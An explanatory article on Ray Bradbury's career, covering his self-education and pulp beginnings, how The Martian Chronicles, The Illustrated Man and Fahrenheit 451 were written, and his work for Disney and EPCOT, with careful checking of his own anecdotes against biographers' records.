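# Ray Bradbury's career: self-education, major books and public life

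## How Bradbury educated himself and entered the pulp magazines

Ray Bradbury (1920–2012) was an American writer of fantasy, horror and science fiction, best known for *The Martian Chronicles* (1950) and *Fahrenheit 451* (1953). He never went to college, but he published more than fifty books and hundreds of short stories. He did as much as anyone to win general readers for science fiction, which serious critics had mostly ignored. Late in life he received the National Medal of Arts and a Pulitzer special citation, an award outside the prize's yearly categories.

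Most of the familiar story of Bradbury's youth comes from Bradbury himself, who retold the same anecdotes for some sixty years, sometimes changing the details. Two biographers have done most of the checking. Sam Weller, his authorized biographer, interviewed him at length and searched local records. Jonathan R. Eller, in *Becoming Ray Bradbury* (2011), worked from letters and private papers.

### Waukegan, Tucson and Los Angeles

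Bradbury grew up in Waukegan, Illinois, a port on Lake Michigan, where his father was a lineman for the power company. His grandfather died when Bradbury was five and his baby sister two years later, and The Paris Review's *Ray Bradbury, The Art of Fiction No. 203* connects those deaths with the losses that run through his fiction. He wrote about the town for decades, usually calling it Green Town. A ravine cut through its residential streets, and The New Atlantis observes that in "The Night" an eight-year-old boy frightens himself there with no ghost or criminal nearby.

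Bradbury's father was often out of work. The family moved to Tucson, Arizona, in 1926 and again in 1932, returning to Waukegan both times. In 1934 they settled in Los Angeles, arriving with $40.

By his own account, Bradbury's most important year was 1932, when he turned twelve. He was imitating Edgar Allan Poe and drawing his own Tarzan comics, and each night after the radio serial *Chandu the Magician* went off the air, he wrote out the script from memory. He described this period to Sam Weller in *The Art of Fiction* (2010), an interview that is his fullest late account of how he became a writer. In it, he credited his becoming a writer to a carnival performer who sat in an electric chair.

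### Mr. Electrico

In the story Bradbury told Weller, a carnival called the Dill Brothers Combined Shows came to Waukegan one weekend in 1932. One of its performers, Mr. Electrico, sat in a chair while a stagehand ran 50,000 volts through him. The next day, driving home from an uncle's funeral, Bradbury saw the tents by the lake, made his father stop the car and ran down the hill. Mr. Electrico taught him a magic trick, introduced him to the sideshow people (among them a tattooed man) and said Bradbury was the reincarnation of a friend of his who had been killed in France in 1918. Bradbury began writing within days and continued for the rest of his life.

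The details differ between versions. In a 1980 essay quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Sideshow Magician Who Inspired Ray Bradbury—Then Vanished*, the performer touches the boy's shoulders and nose with a charged sword and cries "Live forever!" before the funeral. In the 2010 interview, he touches the boy's brow, nose and chin and whispers the words on the evening after the funeral.

A bigger problem is that the dates conflict. Bradbury always said the meeting took place on Labor Day weekend, in early September, after his uncle's death. But his uncle, Lester Moberg, died on 24 October 1932, a week after a robber shot him. When Weller asked Bradbury about this, Bradbury could not explain it. Other relatives had also misremembered the date. Nor has anyone found a record of the Dill Brothers show, though The Paris Review's fact-checker searched the Waukegan newspapers and asked on circus-history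 message boards.

In an account quoted by Chicago Magazine, Weller says that two large circuses were in Waukegan that Labor Day weekend, and that an American Legion festival on the lakefront included a small carnival that the newspapers did not name. The carnival fits the tents by the lake but not the funeral, which was seven weeks later. Smithsonian Magazine's reporter found no show in town on the weekends before and after Moberg's death.

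Bradbury probably joined two real memories, a carnival in September and a burial in October. Eller and Jason Aukerman, the director of the Ray Bradbury Center in Indianapolis, believe Mr. Electrico existed, and electric-chair acts were fairly common in sideshows. But Bradbury explained the episode to Weller as a flight from death towards life, which only works if the funeral and the carnival fell on the same day. He first told the story in public in 1952, twenty years after the event.

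Eller's general verdict, which Smithsonian Magazine also quotes, is that Bradbury "readjusted" timelines "to emphasize the wonder of it". The Bradbury anecdotes that follow usually start from something that happened, but their dates, order and neat causes need checking.

### The library and the typewriter

Bradbury graduated from Los Angeles High School in 1938, during the Depression, when his family had no money for college. He lived with his parents and, as he told Buller in *An Interview with Ray Bradbury*, sold newspapers on a street corner from the age of 19 to about 22, for around ten dollars a week. He told Weller that he went to the public library three nights a week for almost ten years. If his estimate is right, he made roughly 1,500 visits.

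Bradbury chose his own reading. H. G. Wells and Jules Verne were his main models in science fiction. He came to love Thomas Wolfe at nineteen and Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice* at twenty. From John Steinbeck he learned to describe things objectively while still conveying insight, and he studied Eudora Welty to learn how she described a room, a woman's character and an action in one sentence. He also read poetry every day. Eller's work in the private papers shows that Bradbury also had guidance from older writers, who kept telling him what to read.

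His memory of what he read is not exact either. He told Weller that at seventeen he had read everything by Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, but Heinlein published his first story in August 1939, when Bradbury was about to turn nineteen, and Clarke did not start publishing fiction professionally until 1946.

Besides reading, Bradbury copied effects he admired but could not achieve himself. He cut paragraphs out of an old copy of Wolfe and pasted them into his own stories. He also retyped whole sections of other people's novels to learn the rhythm of their sentences. Typing a passage is much slower than reading it, and the typist has to notice every comma and verb.

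Bradbury also taught himself by writing a great deal. He said he had gone to the typewriter every day since he was twelve. He liked to finish a short story in a day, before he could make it too fancy. A few days later he retyped the whole story, adding new words as they came to him and cutting what was slack. *Zen in the Art of Writing* (Bradbury, 1973) lists "work" as its first rule and "relaxation" as its second. In a 1985 interview that appears in the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Remembering a literary giant on his birthday*, he called everything from his first ten years of writing "dreadful".

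### Fandom as a school

Bradbury had no one at the library to read his drafts. He found readers in science fiction fandom, a network of clubs whose members wrote to one another and printed amateur magazines called fanzines. PulpFest's *The Earliest Bradbury* (2020) dates his entry to October 1937, when he joined the Los Angeles Science Fiction League. The Paris Review places it after his graduation in 1938, which is too late because the club's fanzine, *Imagination!*, printed his first published story in January of that year.

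The story was "Hollerbochen's Dilemma". Its hero can foresee danger and stop time to escape it, until too many dangers arrive at once and he explodes. Fans disliked it, and so did Bradbury, who said "I think it was terrible myself", according to *Hollerbochen's Dilemma* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He was better known in the league as a joker who used pen names such as D. Lerium Tremaine.

In 1939 he started his own fanzine, *Futuria Fantasia*, which ran to four issues. Forrest J Ackerman, a leading Los Angeles fan, helped to pay for it. Ackerman also lent him $50 that summer to travel to New York for the first World Science Fiction Convention, where he met Julius Schwartz, a literary agent who sold to the pulps. In August, back in Los Angeles, Bradbury met Heinlein at the league's hundredth meeting.

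Heinlein, thirteen years older, wrote about people more than machinery, and Bradbury later said this had given him the courage to do the same. Leigh Brackett wrote adventure stories set on other planets. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bradbury, Ray*, she coached him in technique from 1941, and he learned her style well enough to complete her story "Lorelei of the Red Mist" for *Planet Stories* in 1946. Henry Kuttner and Edmond Hamilton, both experienced pulp writers, also helped him. In Library of America's *Jonathan R. Eller on Ray Bradbury's journey from the pulps*, Eller says these mentors helped him find out what he was good at. He had almost no background in science and struggled when he tried to write what other science fiction writers wrote. His real subject was how a child feels things and the adult that child becomes.

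### A penny a word

Pulp magazines, named for their rough paper, were the main market for American science fiction before the 1950s. Each specialised in a genre, and they paid even experienced writers only about a penny a word. A 2,000-word story therefore brought about $20, which matches what Bradbury told Buller he earned per story at first, before the price rose to $40. He was making $10 a week from newspapers, so one $20 sale equalled two weeks' income. An agent in New York could take a manuscript from one editor to the next. Editors expected writers to "slant" their work, which meant writing the kind of ghost, detective or spaceship story that the magazine's readers were used to. The slicks, general magazines printed on glossy paper, paid far better and reached many more readers.

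The date of Bradbury's first sale depends on whether unpaid work counts. In 1940 *Script*, a Beverly Hills magazine, accepted his comic piece "It's Not the Heat, It's the Hu—". The Paris Review calls this his first professional sale and says Heinlein helped with it. Bradbury danced around the yard with his mother when the letter came, but he received no money, only copies to show his friends. Publishers Weekly's *Still Talking and Still Listening* (2001) calls the *Script* piece his first published story, which leaves out his work in fanzines. In the 1985 interview, his first story appears in *Weird Tales*, a pulp devoted to the supernatural, when he is twenty. That cannot be right, because Thomas's *Ray Bradbury in Weird Tales* lists his debut there as "The Candle", in November 1942, when he was 22.

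Bradbury's first paid story was "Pendulum". He had written a version by himself, failed to sell it, and printed it unsigned in *Futuria Fantasia* in the fall of 1939. In the story, a scientist's time machine kills the great men who have gathered to watch it. As punishment, the authorities seal him in a giant glass pendulum, where he swings without dying until he is the last man on Earth. Henry Hasse, who had already published in the pulps, helped Bradbury rewrite and lengthen the story, and Schwartz sold the new version to *Super Science Stories*. The payment arrived on 22 August 1941, Bradbury's twenty-first birthday, and the magazine ran the story that November.

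The amount paid is less certain. The usual figure is $15, but Adventures Fantastic's *Bradbury Birthday Bonus Blog*, drawing on notes by the anthologist Sam Moskowitz, gives $27.50 for the two authors together. Half of that is $13.75, the sum usually quoted for a different story, "The Lake". The two payments may have happened to match, or Bradbury, or someone repeating him, may have attached the figure for one story to the other.

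"Pendulum" did not make Bradbury's next stories with Hasse easy to sell. *Early Disappointments* (Eller, 2011) traces what happened to the four more they wrote together in the first half of 1941. Schwartz sold "Gabriel's Horn" that October to *Captain Future*, a superhero pulp, which did not print it until the spring of 1943. The editor of *Amazing Stories* rejected "Final Victim" three times.

### From a noun to "The Lake"

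Bradbury's writing changed when he stopped looking for plots and, in his early twenties, began typing out lists of whatever nouns came to mind. The Marginalian's *Ray Bradbury on How List-Making Can Boost Your Creativity* (2013) quotes his description of the practice from his book on writing. The sample list there begins with the lake, the night, the crickets, the ravine and the attic.

Bradbury would pick one noun and ask why he had written that word down. Then, without planning a plot, he wrote a paragraph or a page about the thing it named, more like a prose poem than a story. He told Weller that these pieces ran to about two hundred words. On the first or second page, a character would appear and start talking, and Bradbury let the character finish the story. He did the same with photographs torn from magazines.

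"The Lake" shows how this worked. The noun reminded him of Lake Michigan and, as he told it, of a girl he had met at the water's edge who went in and never came out. In the story, a boy named Harold, about to leave town, builds half a sandcastle and calls to Tally, a drowned girl, to come and finish it. Years later he returns on his honeymoon. A lifeguard carries a small body out of the water, and on the sand nearby Harold finds half a castle, with a child's footprints leading up from the lake and back into it. He completes the castle, then walks up the beach to a wife who now seems a stranger. The story has little plot and no monster. Bradbury began with a place and a feeling about it, and developed the one supernatural event from them.

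Bradbury wept when he finished "The Lake", and for the rest of his life he called it his first good story. Williams (1995) heard him tell an audience that he wrote it in 1942, after ten years of writing, and that he had learned to write "from the heart, the stomach, the soul". He gave the same date and age, 22, across his interviews. The claim that it was also his first sale without a collaborator is doubtful. "The Candle" was in print by November 1942, and magazines buy stories well before they print them, while "The Lake" first appeared in *Weird Tales* in May 1944.

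The famous list also reads like a reconstruction, made after Bradbury knew which nouns had become stories. He wrote only that his lists "ran something like this", and suspiciously many of the nouns in his sample (the crowd, the scythe, the dwarf, the fog horn) are also titles of stories he went on to publish. A real list from 1942 would surely have contained more nouns he never used. This does not count against the method.

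### Out of the pulps

*Weird Tales* published Bradbury's work in every issue of 1944. Its editors complained that he should "do real ghost stories" but kept buying his stories because readers liked them. Poor eyesight had kept him out of the war, so he could write while it went on. By 1945 he was also publishing in crime pulps and had begun selling to major magazines without an agent's help.

The best-known of those sales was "Homecoming", about an ordinary boy in a family of supernatural creatures. *Weird Tales* rejected it, and Bradbury sent it to *Mademoiselle*, a magazine for young women. In the usual account, Truman Capote, then a junior assistant at the magazine, picked it out of the pile of unsolicited manuscripts. *Mademoiselle* published it in 1946, and it won a place in the 1947 O. Henry Award volume, an annual selection of the best short stories. Bradbury had been writing for *Weird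 Tales* for four years by 1946, so Publishers Weekly is wrong that the magazine accepted his odd stories only after his success at *Mademoiselle*.

In 1947 Bradbury signed with Don Congdon, an agent who could reach book publishers and the slick magazines. That year Arkham House, a small press in Sauk City, Wisconsin, published his first book, *Dark Carnival*, a collection of his macabre short stories, many of them from *Weird Tales*. A reviewer in the *New York Herald Tribune* called Bradbury "suitable for general consumption". Talking to Weller sixty years later, Bradbury called the collection his first novel.

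### Whether college would have hurt him

Bradbury married in 1947 and decided that he had "graduated from the library". He told Weller he was 27 at the time. Elsewhere he said 28, and in the 1985 interview he said he had gone every day, not three times a week. The ages hardly conflict, because he turned 27 in August 1947 and ten full years from 1938 would have made him 28 or nearly so. By either date he had been selling stories for about six years, so his library education continued alongside his career rather than ending before it began.

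He drew a lesson from this that he repeated for the rest of his life: "You can't learn to write in college." He told Weller that teachers have fixed tastes and will push Henry James on a student who has no wish to write like him, while a library lets readers decide for themselves. His view has some merit, since a college course in 1940 probably wouldn't have encouraged a student to love Edgar Rice Burroughs and try to write for *Weird Tales*.

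Bradbury skipped college because he could not afford it, and only later made a principle of it. At Los Angeles High School, Snow Longley Housh taught him poetry and Jennet Johnson taught him the short story. He later dedicated *Zen in the Art of Writing*, a collection named after his 1973 essay, to Johnson as "my finest teacher". After high school, Brackett coached him, Hasse rewrote his work, Kuttner and Hamilton gave him advice, and editors sent stories back. A good writing course offers much the same help, and Bradbury got it free from people who sold fiction for a living. His case is decent evidence that a writer with that kind of help can do without college, but it provides very little evidence about whether college would have harmed him.

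## How the three books of 1950 to 1953 were written

By 1949 Bradbury had been selling short stories for eight years, and his only book, *Dark Carnival*, had come from a small press. The three books that made him famous grew out of magazine fiction. *The Martian Chronicles* (1950) joins stories about Mars into one history, *The Illustrated Man* (1951) connects eighteen unrelated stories with a framing story, and *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) expands a novella to twice its length.

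### The Martian Chronicles

In 1949 Bradbury needed a book contract. His wife, Marguerite, whose job had supported them while he wrote at home, was expecting their first child. Norman Corwin, a friend and well-known radio writer and producer, advised him to go to New York and meet editors. Bradbury told Weller that he took a Greyhound bus, slept at the YMCA for fifty cents a night and carried his stories to a dozen publishers. They all told him that nobody read short stories and asked for a novel, which he didn't have.

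On his last night he had dinner with Walter Bradbury, an editor at Doubleday who was not related to him. The editor asked whether the Martian stories would make a book if someone tied them together, and suggested the title. Ray typed an outline overnight at the YMCA. The editor read it the next morning and offered him $750. The pulps, at a penny a word, would have paid that much for about 37 stories of 2,000 words each.

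Bradbury himself said the idea for the book was older than that dinner. In 1944 he read Sherwood Anderson's *Winesburg, Ohio*, a set of linked stories about one small town, and made a note to write something like it set on Mars, then forgot the note. He also credited Corwin, who heard the plot of "Ylla" at their first dinner, around 1947, and told him to write more like it. But Corwin cannot have started the series, because *Planet Stories* had printed "The Million-Year Picnic", the book's last chapter, in 1946. Bradbury had plenty of material by 1949, but until then he had lacked an editor willing to sell it as a novel.

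Science fiction readers call this kind of book a fix-up, meaning previously published stories joined by new linking passages. In Library of America's *Jonathan R. Eller on Ray Bradbury*, Eller counts fifteen stories and eleven linking passages in the first edition. Bradbury had more Martian stories than he could use. Eller says in Middletown Public Library's *Discussion about Ray Bradbury with author Jonathan R. Eller* (2018) that Bradbury chose the ones that contradicted each other least and rewrote many of them to fit.

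In "Ylla", a Martian woman in an unhappy marriage dreams of a man who is coming from Earth in a rocket, and her jealous husband kills him. The Canadian magazine *Maclean's* printed the story in January 1950 as "I'll Not Ask for Wine", and Bradbury made it the first expedition in *The Martian Chronicles*. The pulps had already printed the other three expeditions as separate stories in 1948, the fourth in June, the second in August and the third in the fall.

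Bradbury had to change details to put the Martian stories in order. In the story of the third expedition, first published as "Mars Is Heaven!", the crew find a town like the ones they grew up in, with their dead relatives waiting on the porches. The town is an illusion created by the Martians, who then kill them. The trap depends on the men remembering the 1920s, which they could easily do when the story was set in 1960. When Bradbury moved it to April 2000, he had to add a paragraph about medical treatments that slow ageing.

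The bridges are mostly very short. In "Rocket Summer", a rocket launch interrupts an Ohio winter, and "The Locusts" describes ninety thousand settlers arriving. Eller compares the bridges to the general chapters John Steinbeck placed between the scenes of *The Grapes of Wrath*. Each magazine story follows a few people, and the bridges add the movement of a whole population.

They also change what the older stories mean. Chicken pox from Earth kills nearly all the Martians, and American settlers try to make Mars look like home. When war breaks out on Earth, almost all the settlers go back. In "The Million-Year Picnic", a father escapes to Mars with his family, blows up their rocket and promises to show his sons some Martians. He takes them to a canal and points at their reflections. In 1946 this was a clever ending to a pulp story. In the book it follows twenty-five chapters of Americans trying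 to remake Mars, so the father's answer means that one family has finally agreed to live there without turning it into another America.

The contents of *The Martian Chronicles* kept changing after 1950. Bradbury took out "The Fire Balloons", about priests who meet bodiless Martians, just before Doubleday set the proofs, and soon regretted it. He put it back in the British edition of 1951, *The Silver Locusts*, and his British publisher moved "Usher II" to *The Illustrated Man* to make room. The first edition with all seventeen stories he wanted appeared in 1963. The 1997 revision dropped "Way in the Middle of the Air", a story about Black Southerners leaving for Mars that by then seemed dated.

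*The Martian Chronicles* won over critics as well as science fiction readers, which was rare. Its most important reviewer was Christopher Isherwood, a British novelist who lived in Los Angeles. Bradbury liked to tell how he ran into Isherwood in a bookshop and gave him a copy. Isherwood reviewed it in the magazine *Tomorrow* in October 1950, and The Paris Review quotes his praise of Bradbury as "truly original" and a "very great and unusual talent". Bradbury felt that the review brought him serious readers, and it very likely did, since a respected literary novelist had vouched for a work of science fiction. But *Collier's* and *The Saturday Evening Post*, two of the biggest slicks, had already printed his stories earlier that year, so the review was not what got him out of the pulps.

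### "There Will Come Soft Rains"

The *Collier's* story was "There Will Come Soft Rains", which became the next-to-last chapter of *The Martian Chronicles*. In 1980 Bradbury called it "the one story that represents the essence of Ray Bradbury". It takes place on Earth and has no human characters.

In *August 2026*, Bradbury (1950) describes an empty house where a voice-clock announces at seven in the morning that it is time to get up. The stove then makes eight pieces of toast, eight eggs, sixteen slices of bacon, two coffees and two glasses of milk, from which a reader can work out that two adults and two children used to live there. A voice from the ceiling gives the date, 4 August 2026, and the place, Allendale, California. Machines clear away the uneaten food and clean the rooms.

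Bradbury implies that there has been a nuclear war without saying so. The west wall of the house is burned black except for five patches where the paint has survived, in the shapes of a man mowing the lawn, a woman picking flowers, a boy, a girl and the ball between them. The family's starving dog comes in and runs about in a frenzy outside the kitchen door while the stove makes pancakes inside. The dog dies, and the cleaning machines burn its body.

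In the evening the house picks its absent owner a poem by her favourite poet, Sara Teasdale, who wrote in 1918 that birds and trees would not mind if mankind perished. Then a windblown branch breaks the kitchen window and starts a fire. The house sprays water until it runs out. By dawn only one wall is standing, and a voice inside it repeats that today is 5 August 2026.

Bradbury told Weller that the idea for the story came from a photograph of a house in Hiroshima with the shadows of its occupants burned into its side. He moved the image to an American suburb. Every machine in the fictional house works as its makers intended, so no malfunction explains the disaster. The horror comes from how little the family's death changes the routine. In WKNO FM's *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026), Eller describes the story as the last 24 hours of what remains of humanity,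 "and all that remains is the technology".

The story's date depends on the version. The *Collier's* version, published two days after the book, is set on 28 April 1985. The book sets it in August 2026, and the 1997 revision moved every date forward by 31 years, making this one August 2057. The 2026 date has now passed without a nuclear war. Eller's remarks come from a radio segment that marked the date on 5 August.

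Adding a separate story to the fix-up may have made the timeline inconsistent. A post in the forum thread *Today is August 4, 2026, in the city of Allendale, California* points out that the book's war began more than twenty years earlier, yet the dog is alive and there is fresh bacon. This is consistent if the war went on for decades and the bomb hit Allendale near its end. The last chapter, set that October, supports this reading, because the family in it has only just escaped from Earth. But Bradbury wrote the story to stand alone, and he probably never worked out the dates.

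### The Illustrated Man

For his next Doubleday book Bradbury used a looser method. A nameless narrator meets a tramp, a former carnival worker whose body is covered in pictures drawn by a woman from the future. At night the pictures move and act out the book's eighteen stories while the narrator watches. The stories did not need consistent dates or planets, so Bradbury could avoid most of the rewriting that the Martian stories had required.

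The tattooed man comes from the sideshow people whom Bradbury said he met through Mr. Electrico in 1932. Eller describes the version of "The Illustrated Man" that *Esquire* printed in 1950 as just a murder tale. Bradbury added the magical moving pictures in the prologue and epilogue he wrote for the book. He developed them further in *Something Wicked This Way Comes* (1962), where a carnival owner holds people's souls in his tattoos.

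"The Veldt" is the first story in *The Illustrated Man* and the best known. *The Saturday Evening Post* published it in September 1950 as "The World the Children Made". George and Lydia Hadley own a Happylife Home, which cooks for them, bathes them and ties their shoes. Their children, Peter and Wendy, have a nursery whose walls turn whatever they imagine into a place with sounds, heat and smells. Lately it has shown nothing but an African grassland, where lions are eating something in the distance.

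The parents hear familiar screams from the nursery. George finds one of his old wallets there, chewed and bloody. A psychologist tells them to shut the room down, and George switches off the whole house. The children weep and beg for one more minute, and he gives in. The children then call their parents into the nursery and lock the door, and the lions come. When the psychologist arrives, the children are having a picnic, and Wendy offers him a cup of tea.

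Eller says that Bradbury mistrusted the people who control technology, not technology itself. This fits much of his fiction, but in "The Veldt" no tyrant or company is behind the killing. The Hadleys bought the nursery because they wanted the best for their children. Lydia complains early on that the house has become wife, mother and nursemaid, and by the time George acts, the children love it more than him. He could have turned the machine off at any point, but he made the mistake of letting it raise the children in his place.

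### From "The Fireman" to *Fahrenheit 451*

*Fahrenheit 451* is set in a future America where firemen burn books. Guy Montag, one of them, begins to doubt his work after meeting Clarisse, a teenager who likes walking and asking questions, and after watching a woman burn herself alive with her library. His wife, Mildred, is absorbed in the wall-sized televisions in their parlour and eventually reports him. Montag kills his captain, Beatty, and escapes to a group of exiles who have each memorised a book. Bombers then destroy the city.

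Bradbury often said that *Fahrenheit 451* came from his short story "The Pedestrian". Late in 1949 a policeman stopped him on a night walk and asked what he was doing, and Bradbury answered that he was putting one foot in front of the other. He turned the encounter into a story about Leonard Mead, who walks alone through a city in 2053 while everyone else watches television. The city has three million people and only one police car, which has nobody in it. The car arrests Mead and takes him to a psychiatric centre.

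In 2006 Bradbury admitted that this account was too simple. He had written "Bright Phoenix", about a librarian who confronts a book-burning censor, in 1947 or 1948, though no magazine printed it until 1963. In "Usher II", from April 1950, a man whose library the authorities have burned takes revenge on the censors by murdering them in a copy of Poe's House of Usher. The book-burning idea therefore came before his encounter with the policeman, and "The Pedestrian" added the link between television and obedience.

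Bradbury combined the two ideas in "The Fireman", a novella of about 25,000 words. According to Eller, he wrote it in the summer of 1950, and *Galaxy Science Fiction* printed it in February 1951. An editor at Ballantine Books then urged him to double its length. He did most of that work in the early summer of 1953 and finished the manuscript by mid-August. The novel, about 50,000 words long, came out in October.

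The best-known story about the writing involves a bag of dimes. Bradbury needed somewhere to work and found a basement room in the library at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where students could rent typewriters for ten cents per half hour. He finished in nine days and spent $9.80. According to History of Information's *Ray Bradbury's Early Dystopian View of Books*, he typed all of *Fahrenheit 451* there, and the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Ray Bradbury, on Fellini and the bag of dimes* (2009) also links the dimes to that novel.

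In a letter reproduced in Laughing Squid's *Ray Bradbury on Writing Fahrenheit 451 in a Library*, Bradbury says that the $9.80 bought "the 25,000 word version of 'The Fireman'", the novella. The Billfold's *The Cost of Writing Fahrenheit 451* (2014) dates the letter to 2006, more than half a century after the event. He says the same in the novel's sixtieth-anniversary edition, as quoted in the blog post *Fahrenheit 451* (2018), but there he says the work took "eight or nine days".

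Ninety-eight dimes bought 49 hours, or about five and a half hours a day for nine days. Writing a 25,000-word draft in that time meant 510 words an hour, a comfortable pace for a man who liked to finish a story in a day. The whole novel would have needed about 1,020 words an hour. Bradbury's letter settles which of the two he wrote, since a fast typist could have managed either.

The mix-up is understandable, because Bradbury returned to the same room in 1953 to expand the story and reportedly took another nine days. Much of the novel may well have been written on rented typewriters, but the famous $9.80 paid only for the first half of the work. The size of his family also seems exaggerated. Kellogg (2012), in *Ray Bradbury and the dime-at-a-time typewriter of 'Fahrenheit 451'*, quotes Bradbury saying that he had "a large family at home" and says that he had a wife and two small children,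 but in the summer of 1950 he had only one child, a baby.

Reviewers disagreed about *Fahrenheit 451*. Groff Conklin, in *Galaxy*, placed it among the great imaginative works of the past decade. Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, who edited a rival magazine, called it "simply padded". Their criticism was fair, since Bradbury had doubled the length of a novella to make the book.

### What *Fahrenheit 451* is about

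Bradbury's explanation of *Fahrenheit 451* changed over the years. In a 1956 radio interview he said he had written it when "too many people were afraid of their shadows" and libraries were taking books off their shelves. He wrote it during Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists. In a 1979 afterword he blamed censorship on minorities of every kind, from Baptists to Zen Buddhists, each wanting to cut something. In 1994 he said the book worked even better now because political correctness was "the real enemy these days".

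Bradbury's 2007 account of the novel caused the most surprise. In *Ray Bradbury*, an interview for LA Weekly, Johnston (2007) reported that he firmly denied the novel was about government censorship or a response to McCarthy, and said it was about television destroying interest in reading. He had once walked out of a UCLA class whose students insisted otherwise. *It's not about censorship, moron* (2007), a MetaFilter post, quotes him from the same period as saying he wasn't worried about freedom, only about "people turning into morons by TV". LA Weekly says he repeated this to the paper in 2009.

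In *Fahrenheit 451*, Captain Beatty tells Montag how the book burning began. As films, radio and television drew mass audiences, he says, everything had to become simpler and faster, and publishers cut the classics down to digests and then to a few lines. A bigger market also contained more groups who might take offence, so writers avoided controversy. He gives the examples of white readers who disliked *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Black readers who disliked *Little Black Sambo*. People gradually stopped reading. By then houses were fireproof and firemen had nothing to do, so the government gave them the job of burning books. Beatty insists that the change "didn't come from the Government down" and attributes it to technology, mass exploitation and minority pressure.

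Beatty has good reason to blame the public, since he is defending his profession to a man he suspects. But Faber, a retired professor who hates the firemen, tells Montag much the same thing, that the public "stopped reading of its own accord". Because the two men agree about this history despite being on opposite sides, the reader is surely meant to believe them.

This supports a good part of what Bradbury said in 2007. He already had the same concern in the early 1950s. Johnston quotes a 1951 letter to the writer Richard Matheson in which Bradbury blames radio for a "growing lack of attention" and says people can no longer settle down with a novel. In May 1953, five months before publication, he wrote in *The Nation* about radio listeners in a trance. The *New York Times* reviewer saw the theme when the book came out, accusing him of a "virulent hatred for many aspects of present-day culture"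 and listing radio and television first.

The pressure groups are there too. A passage in "Usher II" on how censorship began includes the line "there was always a minority afraid of something". But Bradbury narrowed the idea in the 1994 interview. His examples there were Black and gay groups, while Beatty's list includes dog lovers, doctors, lawyers and Swedes. By "minority" Beatty means any part of the market that a publisher is afraid to lose.

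This happened to Bradbury's own book. In 1967 Ballantine published a high school edition of *Fahrenheit 451* that changed about 75 passages. It removed "hell", "damn" and "abortion", and turned a drunk man into a sick one. From 1973 Ballantine sold only this version, and Bradbury did not find out until 1979, shortly before he wrote the afterword about minorities. Much as Beatty describes, the publisher made the cuts to sell books to schools, without any government order.

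His denial that politics came into it is much weaker. McCarthy was probably not the origin, since he became famous only in February 1950 and "Bright Phoenix" is at least a year older. But Congress was already questioning Hollywood writers and directors about communism in 1947, which made Bradbury angry, and he made his 1956 statement much closer to the time of writing than his 2007 one. It is also hard to conclude that the state does not matter in a novel whose firemen burn people's homes and use a mechanical hound to hunt fugitives.

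Hurtgen, in *Archival Domination in Fahrenheit 451*, goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that the state uses television to make its subjects passive and easy to monitor. This contradicts both Beatty and Faber on how the society began, but it is a convincing account of the society Montag lives in. The authorities broadcast the hunt for him live, and when he escapes they have the hound kill a stranger on camera to give the audience an ending.

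## Disney, spaceflight and what he said about machines

Bradbury had written about a nursery that kills and a house that keeps running after its owners die, but from the 1960s he also wrote and spoke for organisations that built robots and rockets. Some of this was paid writing, and much of the rest was friendship or publicity. A landing site on Mars was named for him after he died.

### The World's Fair and Walt Disney

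Bradbury had loved world's fairs since 1933, when his aunt Neva, who worked on the Chicago fair, took him to see it. For the 1964 New York World's Fair, he wrote the narration for a ride through American history in the United States Pavilion. Phil Nichols, a Bradbury scholar who has gone through the author's files, told McCubbin and Overstreet in *The True Story of Ray Bradbury and Theme Parks* that visitors sat in rows on a kind of trolley, which took them past screens and tableaux. Nichols calls the ride a dry run for the one Bradbury later wrote for Disney.

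Walt Disney's company built a mechanical Abraham Lincoln for the same fair. Bradbury used the word "robots" for such moving, speaking figures, which the company called Audio-Animatronics. Bradbury met Disney when he recognised him behind an armful of Christmas presents, introduced himself and asked him to lunch.

Accounts of how Bradbury met Walt Disney differ. Korkis (2012), in *Walt's Friend, Ray Bradbury*, dates the meeting to 1963 and heard Bradbury say it happened on a street in Beverly Hills, with lunch the following week. The Walt Disney Family Museum's *Nothing Has to Die* dates it to 1964, with lunch the next day. Disney's daughter said they met in a department store. The later year fits slightly better because Disney showed Bradbury a Lincoln figure after that first lunch. In 1965 Bradbury wrote that he had gone to see one after hearing people sneer at the Lincoln in New York, where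 the World's Fair opened in April 1964, though he may have been describing a different visit.

Bradbury's friendship with Walt Disney consisted of a few lunches. Nichols, relying on Eller's biography, says the two never met outside Disney's office, where they ate soup and sandwiches or salad at a card table. In 1965 Bradbury offered to help redesign Tomorrowland, the futuristic part of Disneyland. Disney turned him down, saying, "You're a genius and I'm a genius," and that they would kill each other after two weeks. Korkis warns that Bradbury's quotations from Disney are remembered impressions and don't sound much like the way Disney talked. To thank Bradbury for his suggestions, Disney let him take about twenty pieces from the studio's animation archive. Disney died in December 1966.

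Bradbury helped Disney more by defending the parks. In 1958 *The Nation* printed an article by Julian Halevy that compared Disneyland to Las Vegas, and Bradbury sent the editors an outraged letter. He kept defending the parks in print for decades.

### How much of Spaceship Earth he wrote

Walt Disney had planned EPCOT as an experimental city in Florida. Bradbury joined the project about ten years after Disney's death. In July 1976 he told an audience at the California Institute of Technology that he had been helping for several months. NASA's *Why Man Explores* (1976) transcribes the discussion. He still described EPCOT as a city, with 50,000 people, solar and hydrogen energy and twelve kinds of transport, and he hoped that Americans would copy it in 300 new small towns by the end of the century. The company opened a theme park instead, in October 1982. Its central attraction was Spaceship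 Earth, a ride through the history of communications inside a sphere 165 feet across.

Accounts differ on how much of the ride was Bradbury's. Nichols, who has seen drafts from 1976 and 1977, says Disney built pretty much what Bradbury proposed. Jim Hill Media's *A rather Spacey Monday Mélange*, which prints long passages from his script of 22 July 1977, says the designers used only his basic premise.

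In that script, the audience enters a domed theatre and hears voices going back in time, from Kennedy and Martin Luther King to the crowds hailing Caesar. The voices merge into one, called Universal Man. Buildings take themselves apart as the audience sinks into the past. Then the Earth forms, dinosaurs march past and fall, and an ape-man picks up a burning branch. At the end, the audience rises into the future.

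Disney could not have built this as written. As Jim Hill Media points out, the descent Bradbury wanted would have needed a large hole under the sphere, and the water table in central Florida is high. In the finished ride, the cars instead climbed as they went back in time. Theme Park Tourist's *3 Things You Didn't Know About the History of Epcot* (2019) adds that the designers dropped the dinosaurs and condensed Universal Man's speeches into the narration.

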